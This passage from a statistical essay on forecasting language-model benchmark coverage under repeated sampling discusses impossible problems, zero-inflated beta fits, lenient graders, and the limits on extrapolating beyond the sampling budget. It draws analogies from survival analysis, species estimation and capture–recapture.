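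The average success rate is little help in locating the ceiling. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* constructs two difficulty distributions, both with an average p of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.1 between two attempts at a random problem. One is a beta distribution, and the other is a mixture in which 10 of every 19 problems have p = 0.19 and the rest have p = 0. The two distributions therefore have the same coverage as each other after one attempt and also after two. After 100 attempts, coverage is 0.90 for the beta and 0.53 for the mixture, which has practically reached its ceiling.

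### Cure models in survival analysis

Medical statisticians developed the same model for patients who never relapse. In a mixture cure model, a share π of the patients is cured, and the others relapse after a random time. The proportion still free of relapse at time t is

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S₀(t)

where S₀ is the survival curve of the patients who are not cured. If we replace relapse with the first success and time with attempts, S(t) becomes the unsolved fraction, and the cured patients become the impossible problems. In the fertility studies that use the beta-geometric model, their counterparts would be the sterile couples.

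A doctor cannot tell a cured patient from one who will relapse later, so the estimate of π comes from the shape of the whole curve. The estimate is convincing when the curve has levelled off and follow-up has lasted well beyond when relapses usually happen. For some cancers, doctors know from experience that nearly all relapses come within a few years.

Benchmarks have no such time scale. Under a beta distribution with a small α, first successes are spread over many orders of magnitude in the number of attempts, and a curve that looks flat on an ordinary axis may still be falling steadily on a logarithmic one. In the running example, the curve had not levelled off when the evaluator stopped, because the model was still solving about 0.08 new problems with each round of attempts. A cancer researcher with such a curve would probably want longer follow-up before estimating the share of patients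 cured.

### Whether a success probability can be exactly zero

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The standard formula makes all of these probabilities positive, except that the computer rounds extremely small ones to zero. If the evaluator samples from these probabilities without restriction, the model has some chance of producing any finite output, including any correct answer, so in that sense no problem with a correct answer is impossible.

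This guarantee has very little practical value. If a particular proof has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.5, the chance of producing that exact proof is about 10^(−301). Many different proofs may count as correct, which raises p, but not necessarily enough for a success to appear in any feasible number of samples.

Evaluators also usually restrict which tokens a model can sample. A common method, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a chosen total probability such as 0.9. If every correct answer contains at least one token that it removes, p is exactly 0. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, leaves only one possible answer, so p is either 0 or 1.

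Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, discuss such unreachable answers in tasks where a model has to find every valid hypothesis. They note that sampling will never produce a valid hypothesis that has probability zero under a given prompt and decoding scheme, whereas one with a small probability ε takes on the order of 1/ε samples. A benchmark problem requires only one correct answer, so it has p = 0 only if every correct answer is unreachable.

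Length limits can have the same effect. If the evaluator cuts answers off at 4,096 tokens and the shortest correct proof is longer than that, no attempt can succeed. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats running out of tokens as a separate outcome from a wrong answer, and models success at limits from 128 to 4,096 tokens. An evaluator could apply this distinction to the 40 zero-success problems. If all 100 attempts at a problem ended at the limit, raising the limit is a better use of compute than making another 9,900 attempts under the old one.

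The grading can make success impossible too. A programming test may require a library that nobody installed, or check for behaviour that the problem statement doesn't mention. A wrong answer key still leaves some chance of success, since the model may make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. For such a problem, p is the probability of making that mistake, not of solving the problem correctly.

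Results from many systems can show where to look for such faults. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, counted 26 of the 500 software issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark that none of 175 submitted systems had resolved. Those issues may be very hard or their tests may be faulty, and the counts would be the same either way. An evaluator can run the reference solution through the grader. If it fails, the problem is probably broken, but even if it passes, the tests may be too narrow to accept other correct solutions.

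These checks take much less work than running thousands of attempts, and they can justify removing a problem or treating its p as zero without any estimation. They can't find every impossible problem, but they reduce the number that the fitted π must account for.

### Lucky guesses and lenient graders

Other faults set a minimum for the measured success rate. On a multiple-choice question with ten options, random guessing would fail 100 times in a row with a probability of only 0.00003, so zero successes on such a question mean that the model is biased toward a wrong option.

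A lenient grader creates a similar floor on problems that nobody could guess. Let c be the chance that the grader accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The evaluator then observes successes at the rate

c × p + f × (1 − p)

which equals f when p = 0. As long as f is positive, repeated attempts will eventually "solve" an impossible problem. Suppose the running example has 20 impossible problems and the grader wrongly accepts one answer in 10,000. In the first 100 attempts this would produce only 0.2 false successes on average, so the evaluator would probably notice nothing. By attempt 10,000 the grader would have accepted a wrong answer on about 13 of the 20.

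Real graders are often much worse than that. Iyengar used the stricter tests of HumanEval+ to find wrong programs that pass the original HumanEval tests. The share of wrong programs that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and across 17 models it had a strong positive correlation with single-attempt accuracy. A false-acceptance rate measured on an old model may therefore be far too low for a new one. Using several graders doesn't necessarily help. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of eight language-model judges.

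False positives do the most damage on the hardest problems, where there are few real successes to outnumber them. In an example from *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*, a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. With p = 0.01, only 48% of the accepted answers are correct, and with p = 0.0001, fewer than 1% are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that, in a model of mathematical reasoning with a uniform prior on ability, the expected false-positive rate of one more sample rises with the number of samples already drawn.

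A first success on attempt 5,000 is therefore more suspect than one on attempt 5. It also has a large effect on the fit, because a single accepted answer reduces the estimated chance that the problem is impossible to zero. When a problem with no previous successes gets its first accepted answer, someone should read that answer before using it to forecast. In the running example, someone should also read the eight single successes, which largely determine α.

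### Impossible or too rare to matter

A problem with p = 10^(−12) can be solved, but a set of 10,000 attempts would solve it only once in 100 million repetitions on average. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* distinguishes between a strict ceiling, which requires a positive share of problems with p exactly 0, and a practical barrier, where every p is positive but some are too small for any realistic budget or deadline.

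Success counts from a small budget do not distinguish impossible problems from very hard ones, since a problem with a one-in-a-million success rate will also almost always fail 100 times in a row. A fitted π will therefore include problems that the model can solve but very rarely does, so it is better read as the share of problems with success rates far below what the data can measure.

Counting a one-in-a-million problem as impossible hardly matters for a target of 10,000 attempts, since it only changes the problem's forecast from 1% to 0. At 10 million attempts it causes a large error, because the model would almost certainly solve the problem. A fitted ceiling of 0.80 may therefore be a useful summary at one target but a serious underestimate at a larger one, so an evaluator who reports it should also report the largest number of attempts, k, for which it is meant.

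Whether a problem is impossible or only hard also affects what to do next. Better prompts or more training may raise a p of 10^(−12) to something useful, but they won't fix a broken test. If an answer was truncated, changing the decoding settings may be enough. Someone assessing a dangerous capability should be especially reluctant to call a problem impossible when the only evidence is that the model hasn't solved it yet, since an attacker may have a larger budget or a different sampling method.

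### Forecasts with and without the lump

Kazdan and colleagues simulated the simplest case, a benchmark of 100 problems, half with p = 0.3 and half with p = 0. True coverage at their target of 1,000 attempts is 0.5. When they spread their sampling attempts evenly across the problems and fitted a plain beta distribution, the forecast was too high and improved slowly as they added attempts, because the fit could not separate impossible problems from hard ones that were still unsolved.

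An example shows the size of the error. Suppose the model attempts each problem 100 times and solves each possible one 30 times. The best-fitting beta distribution has α ≈ 0.19 and β ≈ 1.4, and its forecast for 1,000 attempts is about 0.73. The evaluator already has reason to doubt this fit, because it implies about 42 problems with no successes and 8 with exactly one, while the data have 50 with no successes and none with exactly one.

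Zero inflation handles this case easily because of the gap between 0 and 30 successes. A problem with p = 0.3 has practically no chance of failing 100 times in a row, so a zero-inflated fit would assign all 50 zeros to the lump and forecast 0.5. The running example has no such gap. Its counts include 4, 3, 2 and 1, as a continuous left tail would produce, and some of its zeros almost certainly belong to that tail.

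Kazdan and colleagues found that their adaptive rule, which always tries the problem with the fewest successes, quickly moved the plain beta's forecast towards 0.5. In this simulation, the rule soon gets one success on each possible problem and then uses all the remaining attempts on the impossible ones. The extra failures are informative, but the rule never stops trying those problems. Their proof that the estimates converge assumes that every p is above 0, so that each problem eventually gets another success and the rule moves on. On a real benchmark with a few broken tests, an evaluator would need to cap the attempts per problem to keep the rule from using all the remaining attempts on the broken ones.

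They also tried a mixed model on real data, combining a continuous distribution with a point mass at p = 0, though their main results use the plain beta distribution. They plot the mixed model's forecasts for CodeContests, MATH and AdvBench beside those of the other methods but don't discuss whether the point mass helps. That would be hard to tell from these data anyway, because even 10,000 attempts per problem barely distinguish p = 0 from one in a million.

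Verine and colleagues report more specific support for zero inflation. They compared hierarchical priors on CodeContests and two sets of short programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval, and found that the appropriate analysis depended on the conditions. Explicit zero inflation was particularly informative when a large share of tasks had p near 0. This is plausible, because a lump at zero can make little difference on a benchmark with few zero-success problems. The lump also affects their judgement of when further sampling will help, because a plain beta always predicts some improvement on a zero-success problem, while a zero-inflated beta allows for the possibility that the problem is impossible.

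Iyengar used nonparametric maximum likelihood, which is more flexible because it does not assume a beta distribution. It fits the difficulty distribution that makes the observed counts most probable, and that distribution can include a share of problems with no chance of success. Iyengar tested the method on the 175 SWE-bench systems, treating each system as one attempt and using samples of 4 to 32 systems to forecast how many issues the larger pool would resolve. The average error was 2.23 percentage points, compared with 1.94 for a fitted power law and 4.75 for the plug-in estimate. The difference from the power law was not statistically significant. Allowing for impossible issues therefore did not improve on the power law's forecast, even though 26 of the 500 issues remained unresolved at the end. However, the pool was only about five times the size of the largest sample, and a ceiling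 on solvable issues matters most when forecasts extend further beyond the sample.

An evaluator can also combine several beta distributions, one of which may be concentrated near zero. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* considers one to four components and chooses the number with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalizes extra parameters. With five attempts at each of 3,600 science questions, a single beta scored best for every model. This is only weak evidence against a separate group of hard problems, because with so few attempts a model often fails every time even when its success rate is 0.2. A mixture of betas would still predict that the model eventually solves every problem, because no component assigns positive probability to a success rate of exactly zero.

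### Problems that six samples missed

In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) approached zero-success problems by changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, instead of sampling more. They tested four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on 1,000 problems each from MATH and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each model first made six ordinary attempts at each problem, using nucleus sampling. These attempts left between 51 and 435 problems with no success, depending on the model and the benchmark.

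They then ran each model six more times without any randomness. One run was plain greedy decoding. In each of the other five, they replaced one internal vector, computed at the last token of the prompt, with something else, such as zeros or random numbers, and let the model continue greedily. These six runs solved between 10.3% and 22.9% of the problems that the six samples had missed. Greedy decoding alone solved at most 6%. (On a multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the six runs solved 25% to 29%, but guessing may explain much of that. Six random guesses among ten options would include the right one 47% of the time.)

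This confirms that a problem can be solvable even after six failed attempts, which is a good reason not to discard such problems from training data. But six attempts is very few. A model will fail a problem with p = 0.1 six times in a row 53% of the time, so ordinary sampling would probably have solved many of the missed problems with more attempts.

A natural baseline for the altered deterministic runs is six more ordinary samples. For Qwen-2.5-3B on MATH, a beta distribution that matches the average accuracy and the share of missed problems predicts that six more samples would solve about 15% of the missed problems. The deterministic runs solved 13%. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the beta distribution predicts about 20%, and the deterministic runs solved 10%. By this rough calculation, the deterministic runs solved no more of the missed problems than extra sampling would have.

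Zhou and colleagues found that each additional sample solved fewer new problems than the last, but this does not establish their claim that more samples would not reliably close the gap. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves that under repeated sampling the gains never grow from one attempt to the next, whether or not any problem has p = 0. In a more direct test, Zhou and colleagues replaced one ordinary sample with one altered run, keeping the total number of runs the same, at between two and nine. The swap solved an average of 1.66 more problems per 1,000 and brought no improvement on four of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, so the altered runs add only a little variety.

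The larger difficulty for a forecast is that the evaluator wants to know p for the unmodified model, and replacing activations produces a different model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the unmodified model would reach these answers in ordinary use. A success from an altered run therefore can't count as a success in the likelihood, and it doesn't prove that p is above 0.

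The greedy runs, by contrast, use the unmodified model. Nucleus sampling never removes the most probable token, so any answer that greedy decoding produces also has a positive probability under sampling. One of the MATH problems asks how many ways there are to arrange ten coloured plates around a circular table without putting the two green ones together. Qwen-2.5-3B got it wrong in all six samples, but its greedy answer, 588, was correct. This rules out p = 0 for that problem, but it doesn't show whether p is one in ten or one in a billion.

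## What success counts cannot determine about large k

The plain beta and the zero-inflated beta both fit the running example, but an evaluator could tell them apart with enough extra problems. Other pairs of difficulty distributions give every possible success count in 100 attempts exactly the same probability. No number of problems can separate such a pair at 100 attempts per problem, even though their coverage at large k can differ.

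### Counts and moments

The m-th moment of the difficulty distribution is the average of p^m across the problems. The expected share of problems with s successes in b attempts is

C(b, s) × average of p^s (1 − p)^(b − s)

Multiplying out the brackets gives no power of p higher than p^b, so the first b moments determine the expected share for every s. In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) estimate the m-th moment from the counts by averaging C(s, m) / C(b, m), the share of m-sized groups of attempts that contain only successes. The estimator of Chen and colleagues uses the share that contain only failures instead, and neither estimator works for groups larger than b. The counts therefore give information only about the first b moments.

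The unsolved fraction at k is the average of (1 − p)^k, whose expansion includes a term in p^k. When k is larger than b, coverage therefore depends on moments that the counts don't determine. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it. Coverage is identifiable up to k = b, but generally not for larger k.

Suppose a model attempts each problem once. On one benchmark, every problem has p = 0.5. On another, half the problems have p = 0 and half have p = 1. The model solves about half the problems on either benchmark, and adding a million problems to each would not change that. With ten attempts per problem, coverage would be 0.999 on the first benchmark and still 0.5 on the second.

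A second attempt at each problem distinguishes these two benchmarks. When every p is 0.5, the model succeeds exactly once on half the problems, but when every p is 0 or 1, it never succeeds exactly once. However, two attempts cannot distinguish distributions of p that share their first two moments, such as the beta distribution and the mixture from *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*.

Occasionally, the first few moments of the distribution of p determine the whole distribution. In one simulation by Kazdan and colleagues, half the problems had p = 0.3 and half had p = 0. The expression p(p − 0.3)² is never negative, so its average over problems is zero only if every problem has p = 0 or p = 0.3. It contains no power above p³, so three attempts at each of enough problems would determine the whole distribution and therefore coverage at every k.

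Tian and colleagues found a real example in Norwegian Kennel Club records of about 8,000 litters. Across litters, the estimated chance that a puppy is male averaged 0.497, and the square of that chance averaged 0.249. If the chances average 0.5, their squares must average at least 0.25, and they average exactly 0.25 only if every litter has the same chance. The chance must therefore have been close to even in every litter. A benchmark with a continuous left tail leaves much more room for disagreement.

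### Bounds on the unsolved fraction

Even without a model of the tail, the unsolved fraction f at b attempts bounds the unsolved fraction at k attempts. Let X = (1 − p)^b be the chance that b attempts at a problem all fail. Then f is the average of X, and the unsolved fraction at k is the average of X^(k/b).

X lies between 0 and 1 and k/b is at least 1, so X^(k/b) is never larger than X. The unsolved fraction at k is therefore at most f. For the other limit, X^(k/b) is a convex function of X, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Together these give

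f^(k/b) ≤ unsolved fraction at k ≤ f

If the observed 0.40 in the running example is the true value of f, the lower limit at k = 10,000 is 0.40^100, or about 10^(−40). Coverage at 10,000 attempts therefore lies between 0.60 and practically 1.

Coverage stays at the lower limit of 0.60 if 40 problems have p = 0 and the other 60 have p = 1. It reaches the upper limit of practically 1 if all 100 problems have the same p, about 0.009. Neither case fits the full counts, because the running example has eight problems with exactly one success, while the first case would produce none and the second about 37.

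The single successes narrow the range considerably for nearby targets. They give a hazard, or rate of new solutions per unsolved problem, of 0.002 around attempt 100, and across a benchmark the hazard can only stay level or fall. Another 100 attempts at each problem will therefore solve at most about seven of the 40 unsolved problems on average, which limits coverage at 200 attempts to 0.67. Using f alone, the limit would be 0.84. At 10,000 attempts the improvement disappears, because practically every problem would be solved by then if the hazard stayed at 0.002.

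The counts also limit how large p can be on the zero-success problems. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) studies the largest probability among categories that have not yet appeared. The rule of three covers one problem chosen in advance, but here the evaluator selects the problems because the model failed on them. A simple correction for all 100 problems gives a limit of ln(100/0.05)/100, or 0.076. With 95% confidence, none of the 40 has a p above that. The failures don't give a lower limit above zero.

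### If the number of problems were unlimited

An example shows how far the full counts could narrow the range at 10,000 attempts. Suppose the true difficulty distribution is a beta with α = 0.2 and β = 1, and that we know the exact distribution of counts after 100 attempts at each of infinitely many problems. Other difficulty distributions with the same first 100 moments would produce the same distribution of counts. The classical theory of moments identifies which of them have the lowest and highest coverage at any target number of attempts.

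| Target k | Coverage with the beta | Lowest coverage with the same counts | Highest coverage with the same counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The distribution with the lowest coverage has p = 0 on 17.5% of the problems. The one with the highest coverage has p near 0.00009 on about 23% of the problems and no lower p on any other, so none of its problems are impossible. No analysis of 100 attempts per problem could tell these two distributions from each other or from the beta distribution.

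The counts determine the success rate at 1,000 attempts surprisingly closely, because some polynomial of degree 100 stays within about 0.0001 of (1 − p)^1000 for every p from 0 to 1, and the first 100 moments determine the average of that polynomial. No polynomial of degree 100 comes nearly as close to (1 − p)^10,000. With unlimited problems, b attempts per problem can resolve success probabilities down to roughly 1/b², instead of 1/b. For 100 attempts, that is 0.0001.

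More attempts would slowly shrink the share of impossible problems that could go unnoticed. For this beta, the largest such share falls from 17.5% after 100 attempts to 2.8% after 10,000.

A real benchmark has far too few problems for its counts to provide this much information. The zero-inflated fit to the running example forecasts a coverage of 0.77 at k = 10,000, which is outside the range in the table. Its expected counts differ slightly from those of the beta, so infinitely many problems would distinguish the two, but 100 problems do not. An evaluator faces ordinary sampling noise up to about k = b², and beyond that a limit that more problems cannot remove.

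### Recovering the whole difficulty distribution

Tian and colleagues asked how accurately anyone can recover the distribution of p from a few trials on each of many coins. They measured error by earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If every problem starts at p = 0.5, moving them all to 0.45 gives a distance of 0.05, while moving half to 0 and half to 1 gives 0.5.

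With t trials per coin, a histogram of the observed success rates has an error on the order of 1/√t, regardless of the number of coins. Tian and colleagues estimate the first t moments and then search a fine grid of values of p for a distribution that matches them. With enough coins, this method's error is on the order of 1/t. They prove that every method has an expected error above 1/(4t) on some distribution, however many coins are used.

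Going from 1/√t to 1/t reduces the error from about 0.1 to about 0.01 at t = 100. But guaranteeing this improvement takes a very large number of coins, because the error bound contains a second term that grows like 3^t/√n for n coins. With 100 trials per coin, that term becomes small only when n exceeds 10^95. The method suits data such as flight delays, where Tian and colleagues recovered the distribution of delay probabilities for 25,156 flights from ten or fewer records per flight.

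Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, obtain stronger results with the nonparametric maximum likelihood method that Iyengar later used for forecasting. Its error matches the 1/t rate while t is at most on the order of log N, where N is the number of coins. For larger t, up to about N^(2/9), they prove that its error is on the order of 1/√(t log N), the best possible rate. Ignoring constants, covering 100 attempts per problem would require a billion problems, though they conjecture that the rate holds over a wider range, which would reduce this to about a thousand.

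They also note that many difficulty distributions can produce the same best-fitting distribution of counts. When that happens, the software returns one of them, and a forecast at large k may depend on which one it returns.

Even a perfect 1/t rate would not make forecasts at large k reliable, because earth mover's distance gives little weight to differences near zero. Suppose 40% of the problems have p = 0.001 and an estimate puts them at 0.000001 instead. The distance between the two distributions is 0.0004, well below the 1/(4t) limit of 0.0025 for 100 trials. If the model has already solved the other 60%, true coverage at k = 10,000 is almost 1.00, but the estimate implies 0.60.

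An error of ε in earth mover's distance can change coverage at k by nearly kε when ε is small. To guarantee coverage within 0.05 at 10,000 attempts from the distance alone, an evaluator would need an error of at most 0.000005. The lower limit of Tian and colleagues implies that no method can guarantee this accuracy with fewer than 50,000 attempts per problem, five times the number being forecast. A good recovery rate is therefore not evidence that a method can extrapolate.

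### Forecasts up to about twice the budget

When k is close to the budget b, the counts support forecasts without assuming anything about the shape of the tail. The shortest possible forecast is for one more attempt at each problem. The Good–Turing estimate of how many problems will be newly solved in that round is the number solved exactly once so far, divided by b. This gives 0.08, the same value that the survival curve gave for attempt 100.

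Longer forecasts go back to butterflies. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping in Malaya with 118 species that he had caught once, 74 that he had caught twice, 44 three times, and so on. Corbet asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer, and Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, recount how their formula adds and subtracts the counts in turn:

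118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75

For a general extension, let t now be the number of further attempts divided by the number already made, and let Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on be the numbers of problems solved once, twice and so on. The Good–Toulmin estimate of newly solved problems is

t Φ₁ − t² Φ₂ + t³ Φ₃ − …

At t = 1, which doubles the budget, the running example gives 8 − 5 + 4 and then further terms from the 43 easier problems. Those terms are mostly noise, since each problem adds or subtracts 1 according to whether its number of successes is odd or even. Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted reduced the noise by giving less weight to higher counts. In a version with three terms, the weights are the chances of at least one, two and three heads in three coin tosses:

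8 × 7/8 − 5 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/8 = 5

The forecast is therefore about five newly solved problems and a coverage of 0.65 at 200 attempts, the same as the power law gave. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) gives a variance formula for such estimates, which puts the standard error at about 3.5 problems. The standard error of the unweighted sum would be about eight problems, which is more than the forecast.

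This is consistent with the moment argument because, at t = 1, the Good–Toulmin formula in effect replaces (1 − p)^200 with (1 − 2p)^100, and the first 100 moments determine the average of (1 − 2p)^100. The two expressions differ by less than 0.002 for every p up to 0.95. They differ by 1 at p = 1, but the evaluator already knows that the model solves those problems, and the weighted version leaves them out.

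The same substitution fails when the target number of attempts is much larger than the number already made. For 10,000 attempts, t is 99 and the first three terms of the Good–Toulmin sum are 792, −49,005 and 3,881,196, although the benchmark has only 40 unsolved problems. Orlitsky and colleagues show that cutting the sum off at a fixed point doesn't help in general, because the remaining terms can leave a large bias. Averaging over many cutoff points works better because the biases alternate in sign and largely cancel. The Efron–Thisted weights are one way of doing this.

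With n observations, these averaged estimators have a mean squared error of at most order n^(−1/t), as a fraction of the square of the largest possible number of new species. Orlitsky and colleagues also prove that no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant in the exponent, so the largest t at which estimates are reliable grows only as the logarithm of n. Always guessing half the maximum gives an error of at most 0.25 on the same scale. Ignoring constants, the estimators' guarantee is no better than 0.25 once t reaches 10 with a million observations, or about 3.3 with 100.

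Their results extend to a model in which each species has its own chance of appearing in every sample, just as each problem has its own chance of being solved on every attempt. The results apply only roughly to a benchmark, however, because the error is then measured relative to the total number of future successes, which easy problems inflate. A guarantee of small relative error could still allow a forecast to be off by all 40 unsolved problems.

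Polyanskiy and Wu (2019), in *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation*, describe more precisely how forecasts deteriorate. For forecasts up to double the original sample size n, the best achievable relative error shrinks roughly like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many observations. Beyond that, the error shrinks like n^(−1/(t+1)), where t is the number of additional observations divided by n. At ten times the original sample, t = 9, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as many observations.

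For targets beyond the logarithmic range, Eriksson assumes a power law, as earlier researchers did. The exponent is then the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number seen at least once. This works when the supply of rare species is nearly unlimited, but a benchmark has a fixed number of problems. In the running example, the exponent would be 8/60, and the formula would predict 51 newly solved problems by attempt 10,000, although only 40 remain unsolved. The fits in "Estimating the prior from the other problems" avoid such impossible forecasts by applying a power law to the unsolved fraction, but they also rely on an assumption that cannot be checked against the counts.

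### Unseen animals and the identifying assumption

Ecologists faced the same difficulty in capture–recapture studies, which estimate the size of an animal population from how often traps catch each marked animal. Some animals are harder to catch than others, and the data don't include those that never entered a trap.

In an invented example, traps catch 50 animals once and 25 twice over two nights. There could be 100 animals, each with a 0.5 chance of capture per night, which would leave 25 uncaught. There could also be 300 animals, of which 22 enter a trap every night and the other 278 each have a 0.1 chance per night. This would produce the same counts, to within rounding, but leave 225 uncaught.

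*Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that this is a general problem. Reasonable models can predict essentially identical captures from populations of very different sizes, so even very large samples cannot distinguish between the models. This is obvious if some animals are impossible to catch, but *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models* (Link, 2004) showed that the problem remains even if every animal has at least some minimum chance of capture.

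Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) replied in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* with a criterion for when the distribution of capture probabilities is identifiable within a chosen family, such as the beta distributions. This is compatible with Link's argument that the data cannot distinguish between families. An evaluator who fits a beta distribution gets an estimate of α that becomes more precise with more problems, but this precision is not evidence that the left tail follows a beta distribution.

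*Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) shows that when no family is assumed for the distribution of detection probabilities, estimates of the undetected share converge to the sharpest lower bound the data can support, so the true share may be larger.

Unlike an ecologist, who can't count the animals that were never captured, a benchmark evaluator knows how many problems had no successes. The evaluator doesn't know how many of those the model could ever solve. If only solvable problems count as animals, the 60 solved problems are the captured ones. The plain beta then implies a population of 100 solvable problems, and the zero-inflated beta in "Separating impossible problems from hard ones" implies 80.

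Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, argue that analysts must state how the unobserved cases relate to the observed ones and justify that assumption from knowledge of the subject, since no test on the observed data can justify it. They separate this identifying assumption from the model of the observed data because the data can help analysts choose only the model, and comparing whole models by fit obscures this difference.

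In a case study, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues estimate civilian deaths in the Kosovo war from four overlapping lists, which together named 4,400 people. Assuming that the American Bar Association's and Human Rights Watch's lists are independent gives an estimate of about 9,700 deaths. An assumption from an earlier analysis, about how all four lists interact, gives about 16,900. They prefer the independence assumption, partly because the two organisations interviewed refugees in similar places and neither tried to seek out or avoid the other's witnesses. They also calculate that if the odds of appearing on the American Bar Association's list were 30% lower for victims missing from Human Rights Watch's list, the estimate would rise to about 12,900.

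An evaluator similarly has to make an assumption about values of p too small for the counts to resolve. The evaluator might assume that the power law continues with the same α down to one in a million, or that a tenth of the benchmark's problems have broken tests. Inspecting the problems or the failed answers may support one of these assumptions, but a better fit to the counts cannot.

If no identifying assumption is defensible, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend giving no estimate at all. Benchmark evaluators need not be that strict, because coverage cannot exceed 1, whereas the number of unseen animals or victims may have no upper limit. In the running example, an evaluator can still report coverage of about 0.65 at 200 attempts, with its standard error, and a range from 0.60 to 1.00 at 10,000 attempts.

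## How the treatment of zeros changes the forecast

A range from 0.60 to 1.00 is little help to someone deciding whether to pay for more attempts, so evaluators usually choose one treatment of the zeros and report a single forecast. The table shows the forecast for the running example under each of the main treatments. Every row counts the 60 problems with at least one success as solved.

| Treatment of the 40 zero-success problems | Newly solved by attempt 10,000 | Coverage at 10,000 | Attempts per problem for 90% coverage |
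|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate (p = 0) | 0 | 0.60 | no number suffices |
| Uniform prior on each problem (α = 1) | 39.6 | 0.996 | 400 |
| Jeffreys prior on each problem (α = 0.5) | 36 | 0.96 | 1,600 |
| Logit-normal fitted to all problems | 29 | 0.89 | 14,000 |
| Beta fitted to all problems (α = 0.2) | 24 | 0.84 | 100,000 |
| Beta with α = 0.1 | 15 | 0.75 | 100 million |
| Half the zeros impossible, α ≈ 0.4 for the rest | 17 | 0.77 | no number suffices |

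The running example is evidence against the first three rows. The plug-in estimate predicts no successes on the 40 unsolved problems, although the model was still solving new problems around attempt 100. Another 100 attempts per problem would solve about 20 of the 40 under the uniform prior and about 12 under the Jeffreys prior, but the eight problems solved exactly once suggest at most about seven.

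The uniform prior is also too optimistic on real benchmarks. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) selected 1,000 problems from the large mathematics dataset DeepMath that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had failed 128 times each. Another 128 attempts per problem solved 19.0% of them. A uniform prior predicts 50%, the Jeffreys prior 29% and α = 0.2 about 13%, so the best match is an α of about 0.3. The paper also selected MATH problems that various models had failed 100 times. Fifty more attempts per problem solved between 11% and 25% of these, depending on the model, which corresponds to an α between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. The uniform prior was too optimistic for all of those models, while the Jeffreys prior would have been about right for one or two.

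The last four rows are harder to rule out. One uses α = 0.1, which is just below the interval of 0.11 to 0.31 estimated from the counts, and the other three treatments fit the counts well. Their coverage forecasts range from 0.75 to 0.89.

### The budget for 90% coverage

For forecasts that follow a power law, the budget in the last column of the table comes from the formula in "Estimating the prior from the other problems". If 40% of the problems are unsolved after 100 attempts and the target is 10% unsolved, the budget is 100 × (0.4/0.1)^(1/α), or 100 × 4^(1/α), attempts per problem. Halving α from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies this budget by about a thousand but lowers the coverage forecast at 10,000 attempts by only nine percentage points.

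Coverage understates how much the treatments disagree. The 40 unsolved problems account for 0.40 of coverage, so forecasts of coverage can differ by at most that much, while forecasts of the budget can differ without limit.

The coverage curve is also nearly flat at 90%. With α = 0.2, ten problems remain unsolved after about 100,000 attempts each, and doubling the attempts solves only 1.3 of them. An error of one or two problems in the forecast at that point therefore means an error of a factor of two or more in the number of attempts needed.

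Singh and Singh give a real example of a forecasting error that is hard to see in coverage. They took 127 GSM8K problems that Llama-3-70B-Instruct had attempted 10,000 times each and fitted a beta distribution to the counts expected from 64 attempts per problem. The fit forecast an unsolved fraction of 0.00001 at 1,000 attempts, but the fraction calculated from the full data was about 0.002. The coverage forecast was still excellent, at 99.999% compared with 99.8%, even though the forecast unsolved fraction was too low by a factor of about 200. Nearly all of the unsolved fraction came from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. It solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, so the fitted distribution had almost no left tail.

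### Two fits that agree at 100 attempts

The plain beta and the zero-inflated beta give budgets of 100,000 attempts and infinity, yet they predict nearly the same low counts.

| | Solved once | Solved twice | Solved three times | Coverage at 1,000 | Coverage at 10^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 8 | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| Plain beta, α = 0.2 | 8 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| Zero-inflated beta, α ≈ 0.4 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

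(These counts use the simple ratios for large b, so the zero-inflated figures differ slightly from the exact ones given earlier.)

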